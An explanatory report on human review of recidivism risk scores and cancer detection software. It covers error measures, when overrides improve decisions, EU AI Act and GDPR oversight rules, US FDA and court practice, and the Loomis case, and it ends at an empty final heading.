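# Human oversight of recidivism scores and cancer detection software: what the evidence shows

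## What risk scores and cancer software predict, and what a reviewer can add

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring rule that uses facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, to predict the risk that the person will commit another crime or miss a court date. Courts in the United States and many other high-income countries consult these instruments when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. Cancer detection software estimates how likely it is that a medical image, such as a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), shows a cancer. In most places, neither kind of tool is used alone to make decisions. A reviewer, meaning the judge, parole board member or clinician who sees the output, can depart from it, which is called an override. Legislators, courts and hospitals rely on reviewers to catch the tool's errors.

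A judge sentencing a man for burglary must choose between prison and probation, and a report in the file puts the man in the "high risk" band. A radiologist reads a screening mammogram after software has marked a small dense area or given the image a score, and must either call the woman back for more tests or let her go until the next screen. The judge has also heard the man speak, and the radiologist may have the woman's earlier mammograms. What either of them can add depends on how the tool produced its output and how often it is wrong.

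### How the tools produce advice

Most recidivism scores are sums that a clerk could do by hand. Each recorded fact about the defendant, x, carries a weight, w, and the score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A hypothetical instrument gives 2 points for being under 23, 1 point for each earlier conviction and 2 points for a pending charge. A 21-year-old man with three earlier convictions and no pending charge scores 5. If 40% of the people who scored 5 in past records reoffended, his predicted risk is 40%.

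In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that most instruments now in use are of this older statistical type and make little use of machine learning. The weights of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US bail score with nine factors, seem to come from a standard regression whose results the developers rounded to whole numbers. The company behind COMPAS, a prominent commercial score, publishes little about how the score works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is also close to a weighted sum. The developers of OxRec, a reoffending score validated in Sweden and the Netherlands, published all the coefficients and the final formula, according to *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*. Such openness can help a reviewer, because a judge who does not know that the score already includes earlier convictions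 may count them a second time.

A short sum like this would be useless on a mammogram, which consists of millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Developers therefore train a neural network, a program with very many adjustable weights arranged in layers. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, explain the general method with photographs. Training on photos with and without faces produces a function that predicts whether a new photo contains a face. For cancer software, the photos are scans, each labelled with whether the patient turned out to have cancer. The network produces a number for each scan, and the training procedure compares it with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats many times across the whole collection. Developers never specify what a tumour looks like, so a radiologist who wonders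 why the software marked a spot has no list of points to check, unlike the judge using the made-up score above.

Both tools produce a probability or something like one, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the report reads "high risk" or a mark appears on the image. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from gynaecology. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and specialists often recommend the more extensive operation when that probability is at least 10%. A surgeon who uses that threshold is willing to perform up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. At 5% the figure is nineteen, and at 40% it is three for every two. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds ranging from 5% to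 40%.

Choosing a threshold requires a judgment about which mistake is worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts, where data cannot settle whether a 35% risk of reoffending should count as high. A reviewer who disagrees with a flag may therefore accept the predicted risk and object only to the threshold.

### Counting the errors

As a made-up example, suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases, and half of them turn out to have the outcome it is meant to predict (a cancer or a new offence).

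| | Outcome present | Outcome absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's advice: yes | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 500 |
| Tool's advice: no | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a false alarm, such as a "high risk" label on a defendant who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a missed case. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool detects, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool correctly clears, also 80% here.

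Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how common the outcome is. In the table, four flags in five are right. If a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity screens 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, it finds 8 of the cancers and raises 198 false alarms, so only 8 of its 206 flags are right. Accuracy, the share of all advice that is correct, can mislead even more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

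Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, so researchers usually report the AUC, or area under the curve, which covers all thresholds. For a recidivism score, it is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) searched for validation studies of 11 common instruments. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among their authors, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. They rated all but two of these 16 studies as having a high risk of bias. Smaller studies and studies by developers tended to report higher AUCs.

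Bail scores do about as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. They also cite an older meta-analysis of 68 studies, with average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. These AUCs are modest, since a score with an AUC of 0.70 ranks a reoffender and a non-reoffender in the wrong order in three out of ten pairs. The invented tool in the table would ordinarily have an AUC of 0.8 or more, better than nearly all the real ones.

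An AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues show that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but doctors following the model would then avoid extensive surgery even for women at extremely high risk. Courts could have the same problem without knowing it. Fazel and colleagues note that a "high risk" band might correspond to a real reoffending rate of 30% or 70%, and an AUC does not show which. Only two of the 36 studies in their review reported calibration. Both concerned Static-99, a score for sexual reoffending, and in one the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

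Even good calibration and a high AUC do not show that a tool improves decisions. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUC threshold establishes that a model is useful, because the measure ignores the consequences of each kind of error. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) distinguish decisions made by a human alone, by AI alone, and by a human with AI. AUC describes only the performance of AI alone. Comparing human-with-AI decisions against those of a human alone shows whether the tool helps, and comparing them against those of AI alone shows whether the reviewer helps. A reviewer who ignores the tool's good advice and follows its bad advice can cancel out the benefit of its accuracy.

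### What the reviewer has that the tool lacks

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, the tool computes its prediction from recorded facts, X, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge has X too, along with U, facts about the case that never enter the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also influenced by noise, ε, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, which carries little or no information about what the defendant will do. The tool's prediction is f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g are how each turns information into a prediction.

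The scheme also applies to radiology. For software that reads a single mammogram, X is the image, U might include a lump the woman has felt, and noise might include the radiologist's memory of a cancer missed last week.

Reviewers help when they use U and do harm when they follow noise, but the two can feel alike to the person deciding. For example, remorse is listed as a useful fact and demeanour as a distraction, yet a judge perceives remorse largely through demeanour.

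Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the information or the noise dominates, using records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict judges' release decisions from recorded facts alone. This "predicted judge" reproduces the judges' habits without their U or their noise. If judges mostly picked up real information in the courtroom, they should have outperformed it. They did much worse, and the researchers concluded that the unrecorded factors "create noise, not signal". Part of the comparison relies on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved, and the result is for judges as a group, so some may still use U well. Judges also made mistakes with X. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, they gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk people whose charge was minor and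 to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

Research outside New York has found similar results. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured human judgement, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending more accurately. But this compares the tool alone with the human alone. A judge who predicts less accurately than the score across the whole caseload could still improve on it by overriding it only for the few defendants about whom the judge knows something important that isn't in the record.

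### When overrides help

The tool in the table is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Its advice is yes-or-no, so each override either corrects an error or introduces one. Suppose Reviewer A overrides the tool 100 times and is right in 70 of those cases. A corrects 70 errors and introduces 30, which raises the number of correct decisions to 840. Reviewer B overrides the tool 300 times and is right in 90 of those cases. B corrects 90 errors and introduces 210, which lowers the number of correct decisions to 680.

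B has some skill, because 30% of B's overrides are right. Random overrides would be right 20% of the time, since that is how often the tool errs. B also catches more of the tool's 200 errors than A does. Someone who counted only the errors caught would therefore prefer B, and would end up with 160 more wrong decisions.

If a reviewer makes n overrides and a share p of them is correct, the number of right decisions changes by

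np − n(1 − p) = n(2p − 1)

which is positive only when p is above one half. So when both errors count equally, overrides must be right more than half the time. That requirement stays the same however good the tool is, but a better tool makes it harder to meet. Against a tool that errs in 20% of cases, the reviewer has to pick out cases in which errors are more than two and a half times as common as usual. Against one that errs in 5%, they must be more than ten times as common.

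In practice, misses and false alarms are seldom equally harmful. If a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm, changing the tool's "no" to a "yes" reduces expected harm when p, the chance that the change is right, is above 1/(k + 1). Changing a "yes" to a "no" does so when p is above k/(k + 1). The 10% threshold for ovarian surgery corresponds to k = 9. With that value, a doctor needs to be right more than 10% of the time when acting on cases the software cleared, and more than 90% of the time when dismissing its flags.

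Under this rule, B's result depends on the direction of the overrides. If all 300 turned a "no" into a "yes", B prevented 90 misses, which count as much as 810 false alarms, and added 210 false alarms. That is a large improvement, even though B's accuracy dropped to 68%. If all 300 turned a "yes" into a "no", B removed 90 false alarms but created 210 misses, which is much worse than it looks when both errors count equally. Courts may weigh the errors the opposite way. If jailing a harmless person is considered three times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, overriding a "high risk" label to release someone does more good than harm when the judge is right more than a quarter of the time. Overriding a "low risk" label to jail someone does so only when the judge is right more than three quarters of the time.

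Reviewers can defer to a tool too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a possible example, in which pathologists used a program to tell types of liver cancer apart. Their accuracy rose when the program was right and fell when it was wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. If a reviewer never overrides the tool, the number of right answers stays at 800. If a reviewer never looks at the output, the result is the same as a human working alone.

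To detect either fault, one has to know how the cases turned out, not just how many overrides there were. B's 300 overrides would have brought the total to 900 if 200 of them had been correct.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

That knowledge is often unavailable in court cases, because researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge released that defendant. The cases with known outcomes are therefore a sample that judges selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this difficulty.

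When a reviewer overrides the software, the outcome is recorded in only some cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lender whose data he once analysed. When a loan officer approved an application and the software predicted default, the repayment record showed which of them was right. When the officer refused an application the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. Similarly, when a judge grants bail against a tool's advice, the outcome shows whether the judge was right, but when a judge jails someone the tool would release, there is no outcome to check. Suppose judges do this to 100 defendants in 1,000. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 might have offended if released, so the judges could have made anywhere from 100 more mistakes than the tool to 100 fewer on these cases.

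Researchers cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts if judges also act on information outside the record. That information is what a reviewer can add to a score, and defendants jailed because of it differ from those released in ways the record does not show. Stronger studies use some element of chance. Kleinberg and colleagues use the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges, and Ben-Michael and colleagues randomise whether the judge sees the tool's advice.

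Medicine has a milder version of the problem, because a radiologist can in principle find out whether either decision was right. When a radiologist calls a woman back, further tests usually settle whether she has cancer. If the radiologist clears her, a missed cancer tends to come to light later, either at the next screen or before it is due (an interval cancer). The answer may take years, and some patients never get one. A judge can learn from mistaken releases but hardly at all from mistaken detentions, because nobody finds out how a jailed person would have behaved if released.

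Feedback affects how well people predict reoffending. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which lay people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. Under similar conditions, with immediate feedback on each answer, the researchers found nearly the same result. On three other datasets, algorithms predicted better than people, especially when participants, like judges in their normal work, received no immediate feedback.

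The outcomes that courts do record are also imperfect. Studies usually measure reoffending by rearrest or a new conviction, but many crimes lead to neither, and arrests depend on how many police an area has. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more confidence in studies of missed court dates.

Judges also weigh retribution and deterrence at sentencing, so a judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison for a grave crime may agree with the score entirely. It would be a mistake to count that sentence as a failed prediction. Counting right and wrong overrides therefore assesses only part of the judge's decision at sentencing. Bail decisions are closer to pure prediction, and New York law tells judges at bail hearings to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court.

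## What laws and regulators ask of the human reviewer

Legislators have begun to specify what they expect of the judge or doctor who sees a tool's output. The most detailed text is the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and lists what those people must be able to do. US law, by contrast, treats human review as a reason to leave some medical software unregulated.

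### The five abilities in Article 14

The Act splits duties between providers, usually the companies that develop a system, and deployers, such as the hospital or probation service that uses it. *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for malfunctions. A judge using a recidivism score, for example, would need to know what share of people rated "high risk" reoffend. Validation studies rarely report calibration, so many providers would have to do new research before they could tell the judge.

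Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as relying on the output automatically or too much. The list has no item on algorithm aversion, the opposite problem, as when a judge ignores every score. Awareness is also a weak requirement, because a radiologist can know that people over-trust software and still follow a wrong mark. For this reason, experiments on automation bias measure what people do with bad advice.

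Reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation methods. This is fairly easy when the output is a short weighted sum, but hard when cancer software marks a spot without giving reasons.

Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all. The Act attaches no condition to this power, so they need not show that departing from the output is likely to be right. They must also be able to halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. Being able to halt it matters more for software running on live video during a colonoscopy than for a score printed in a court file.

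All five items concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. It adds a stricter rule only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it (with exceptions for police and border authorities). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the separate requirements that the provider must also meet, on matters such as data, accuracy and record keeping. Human reviewers are there to address the risks that remain after the provider meets these requirements, including errors that the developers failed to remove.

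The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authority is easy to overlook, but a junior doctor who has to defend every departure from the software's output to a superior may not feel able to override it.

Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months is short for checking overrides, because a new offence or an interval cancer may take years to come to light. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months can no longer compare the system's advice with those later outcomes.

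### Which tools count as high-risk, and from when

The Council of the EU explains that a system can become high-risk in two ways, either through a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, or through the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

Point 6(d) of Annex III covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, provided the assessment does not rest on profiling alone. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so prisons and probation services can fall under it. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts. A bail score that a judge uses fits most naturally under point 8(a).

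Cancer detection software falls under Annex I of the EU AI Act as a medical device. ITCKO's *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary written around the time of the May 2026 political agreement to amend the Act, lists medical devices among the Annex I products. Such a product is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as EU law does for most software that informs a diagnosis.

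None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. As of October 2026, the Commission's online text showed no later amendment. A European court could therefore have to provide competent oversight of a bail score eight months before a hospital has to do the same for mammogram software.

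### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

One part of the Act that affects reoffending tools has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that use only profiling, or only personality traits and characteristics, to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated evaluation of personal aspects such as behaviour or economic situation. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Article 5 bans.

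The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give examples of prohibited and permitted uses. Police may not predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. A prison authority may use a profiling tool when deciding on early release if the profile only supports a human assessment of past offences and behaviour relevant to rehabilitation. A judge may use a risk tool at a pre-trial detention hearing, even if the tool was trained on age group, social behaviour, income and employment status as well as criminal history.

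The bail example fits the exemption awkwardly because the Act's wording concerns a person's involvement in a past crime, while a bail judge wants to know what the accused will do next. The Commission deals with this by treating the judge's own assessment of the case as the basis of the decision and the tool as support. It also warns that anything added to a profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban. If judges followed the score every time, it would be hard to argue that their assessment met that standard.

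The Commission also cites a 2022 ruling by the EU Court of Justice on software that screens air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The court required a person to review each positive match individually, using objective criteria. This review can catch false positives but not false negatives, because nobody reviews the passengers whom the software cleared.

Both the ban and the high-risk duties apply only to "AI systems", which the Act defines partly by their ability to infer how to produce an output. A score that a clerk can work out by adding up points may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines give OxRec, the reoffending score with a fully published formula, as an example of crime prediction by AI. But McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, say that OASys, a statistical assessment introduced in England and Wales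 in 2002, does not incorporate AI. If EU courts decided that simple scores were not AI systems, a judge using one would have none of the support that Article 14 provides for, but would face the same decision about when to depart from the score.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision.

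In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay and passed it to a bank. The bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, applicants would be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

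Under the ruling, the reviewer's actual behaviour matters as well as their formal powers. This is hard to apply because a radiologist who agrees with the software in 97% of cases may be deferring to it, or may have read every image herself and reached the same answer. Only information about what she would have decided without the software can distinguish the two. The court also set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

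The GDPR covers hospitals, but a separate directive governs data that police, prosecutors and criminal courts process to deal with crime. The directive has its own restriction on solely automated decisions. SCHUFA therefore does not settle whether a bail score counts as a decision, although its reasoning would fit a court whose judges almost always follow the score.

### US law: software that a doctor can check

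In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the other three criteria. The software must display, analyse or print medical information, must support or give recommendations to a health professional, and must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

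A program that recommends a drug from a patient's records and shows the guideline behind its advice might be exempt from the FDA's supervision of medical devices. Software that marks a mammogram or a colonoscopy video is still regulated as a device because it analyses images, no matter how clear its explanations are. This distinction makes some sense, because a doctor can look up a guideline and check that it fits the patient, but has no comparable way to check a neural network's reasoning. A radiologist can look at the image again, but this only provides a second opinion and doesn't show how the software reached the first.

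The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026, replacing a version three weeks old. According to the National Law Review, the revision dropped most of the wording under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed one of the criteria. The agency now considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the basis of the advice. Some such software still fails. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the example of a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which the FDA would continue to regulate.

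Time pressure is worth considering, because a doctor with two minutes to act may never open the page that explains the advice. But the statutory test concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a developer can satisfy it with a clear explanation that few doctors read. The program is then exempt from the review in which the FDA might have asked how doctors use it.

### The criminal courts in the United States and England

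American courts have no comparable general rule for recidivism scores. *Judging Risk*, a 2020 law review article, observed that US criminal justice lacked regulations on matters such as assessment criteria, peer review and standards of judicial review, even though federal law requires periodic risk assessment of nearly all federal prisoners. Judges and legislators have instead made rules state by state, ranging from Wisconsin's *State v. Loomis*, which let judges consult a score as advice, to a Louisiana parole law that makes a score binding.

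In England and Wales, the government asked Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, how to reduce the backlog in the criminal courts. He published the second part of his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* in February 2026. As Szaniszlo reports in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*, Leveson warned that predictive tools have too much potential for bias and should not replace human judgement. He favoured AI for other work, including transcription, translation and summaries of case files.

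His review is advice to government and has no legal force, and other official advice conflicts with it. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a separate sentencing review of May 2025 that proposed AI tools to help determine who is suitable for a community sentence. They also note that AI summaries of police files could affect how much information reaches the probation officer who writes a pre-sentence report. That would matter even in a court with no predictive tool, because these reports give judges some of the facts that scores leave out.

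### Green's objection, and the case for keeping a person

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that human involvement be meaningful.

Green argues that all of these policies assume reviewers can judge the quality of a tool's advice and correct it when it is wrong. But in the research he reviewed, people often followed bad advice, rejected good advice and could not reliably tell the two apart. A rule against solely automated decisions has another weakness, because an agency can comply by adding an official who approves nearly everything.

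He also argues that oversight policies can legitimise flawed tools. An agency that wants to buy a doubtful risk score can answer its critics by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. If the score then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge. In the Commission's bail example, the tool falls outside the ban partly because of the judge's assessment. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people regard oversight as a panacea.

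Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. To present judges as a safeguard on a bail score, for example, it would need evidence that they catch the score's errors. If there were no such evidence, the agency would have to test the arrangement first, with people doing the reviewer's job. The public or its representatives would then examine the justification and could reject the tool.

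Green's rule would remove the easiest excuse for buying a bad tool. It could also delay a good one while the agency gathers evidence, even though judges who decide without a score face no such test. If the score would do better than the judges it advises, some defendants would stay in jail unnecessarily during the delay. A fair version of the rule would therefore compare the proposed arrangement with current practice rather than require it to be free of error.

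Accountability is one reason for keeping a human reviewer that has little to do with catching errors. The law can require a judge to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. This works only if the judge had a real choice. Blaming a doctor who had no time to check the software and no authority to overrule it doesn't make the next mistake less likely.

People also need some way to contest a decision. If a defendant tells the judge that a conviction in his file belongs to another man with the same name, the judge only has to check that claim. This is much easier than searching every output for mistakes without help, so Green's evidence about the harder task counts less against appeals. This suggests that a well-run appeal might do more good than a reviewer who glances at every case.

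The remaining argument is that people have information the tool lacks. The Commission warns that predictions from historical data can overlook crucial individual circumstances. This is plainly true in some cases, such as that of a defendant who has just had a stroke and can no longer walk. But Kleinberg and colleagues' New York study suggests that judges as a group lose more by reacting to noise than they gain from such facts. Courts need a way to consider these facts, though giving judges unlimited discretion in every case may be a poor way to do it.

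### Assumptions that researchers can test

A human reviewer can safeguard against a tool's errors only if the reviewer notices them, is free to override the tool, and does so in the right cases.

To test whether reviewers notice errors in software's advice, researchers can give them cases with known answers and make some of the advice deliberately wrong. They also need a comparison group that gets no advice, because some cases are so hard that radiologists would misread them anyway.

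Even when a statute lets reviewers depart from a score or software result, their freedom to do so depends on whether an override needs extra paperwork or a supervisor's approval, and on whether they get more blame for a bad outcome after overriding than after complying. If an agency removes the paperwork and overrides double, reviewers were previously less free than the statute implied.

Whether oversight helps depends on whether reviewers depart from the tool's advice in the right cases. This is the hardest assumption to check, because checking it requires outcomes that courts often lack. The hypothetical tool gives right advice in 800 of 1,000 cases, and both kinds of error count equally. Suppose a reviewer suspects 100 of the 200 wrong answers and 120 of the 800 right ones, and overrides the tool in 80% of each group. She corrects 80 errors and introduces 96, so the number of right decisions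 falls to 784, even though she could have all five of the abilities in Article 14.

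## Recidivism scores in Wisconsin and Louisiana: one advisory, one binding

In Wisconsin, a judge may consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing but must have other reasons for the sentence. In Louisiana, most prisoners may apply for parole only if their score is low enough, and the parole board cannot override a score it thinks is too high. Developers built both scores mainly to help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision, but both states later began using them to help decide who should be in prison.

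### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) set out the facts of *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* for the state's Supreme Court. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

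The judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS uses the criminal file and an interview with the defendant to rate the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending on scales from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also contained an instruction that risk scores are not intended to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless presented Loomis's scores as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools. He imposed prison terms totaling six years, followed by five years of supervision.

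Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that courts have very little information about how COMPAS works and don't know whether it compares a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge said that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings, and that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them.

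It would be hard for the judge to know this about himself, because he had already seen the scores when he weighed everything else. The scores were also likely to match his own assessment, since COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. The answers recorded for Loomis included twelve earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. A judge who cites both that history and the score as reasons for prison counts much of the same information twice.

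### Secrecy, group data and sex

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

Loomis complained, among other things, that COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treats its method as a trade secret, although defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. Checking the answers would catch a clerical error, but it would not help him show that COMPAS gives too much weight to arrests.

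He also objected that COMPAS predicts from the behaviour of a group, whereas Wisconsin courts must sentence the individual. The court largely accepted this description of the tool. It cited the Department of Corrections' example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision. Such an offender will score medium or high for violence even without having committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases and encourages them to override it. The court expected similar discretion from judges. Bradley cited no figures on how often the staff's overrides are right.

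Loomis's remaining complaint was that COMPAS takes sex into account. He believed that being male raised his score directly, while the state said that COMPAS compares each offender with others of the same sex. The court held that taking sex into account makes predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. Because he had not brought an equal protection claim, the court did not decide whether a statistically accurate generalisation about men can still be unlawful discrimination.

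### What a Wisconsin judge may do with a score

The court upheld the sentence and set rules for future cases. A judge may treat COMPAS as one relevant factor when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether community supervision would be safe and effective, and setting the conditions of probation or supervision. The judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

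These rules are difficult to follow together. For a defendant like Loomis, the alternative to community supervision is prison, so a judge who uses the score to assess whether supervision would be safe is also using it to help decide whether to imprison him. Diversion raises the same difficulty, because if two burglars would both otherwise go to prison and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the score has determined which of them goes.

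Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to clarify the boundary by writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell from a transcript which of the two a judge had done.

Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list the limits on its use and should carry five further warnings. Judges can act on some of these warnings more easily than others.

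| Warning | What a judge could do with it |
|---|---|
| The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores. | Check the recorded answers for mistakes, without knowing how far a correction would move the score. |
| Scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. | Look for facts that set this defendant apart, without knowing for certain which of them the score already covers. |
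| Some studies have raised questions about whether scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk. | Treat a minority defendant's high score with more doubt, without knowing how much more. |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, no Wisconsin validation study exists yet, and tools need constant monitoring and updating. | Ask for a local study. Until there is one, nobody can tell the judge how often Wisconsin defendants with a given score reoffend. |
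| The developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. | Use the score only for treatment and the conditions of supervision. |

Only the last warning gives the judge a clear action to take without knowing how COMPAS works. The others are reasons to trust the score less, but a judge has no way to tell whether to treat a high score as slightly high, average or worthless.

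Justice Shirley Abrahamson would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that the justices repeatedly asked at oral argument how COMPAS works, and that the lawyers on both sides had few answers. The court refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, although Abrahamson wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get". A trial judge with a bar chart and a page of warnings is in an even weaker position to evaluate the tool.

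No published study seems to have tested whether the warnings changed sentences in Wisconsin, although researchers have measured judges' responses to scores in other states. Loomis's case gives some reason to doubt that they did. The report on him already carried the instruction about prison and severity, and the judge still mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight, but its main evidence was the judge's own later account.

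### How accurate COMPAS was

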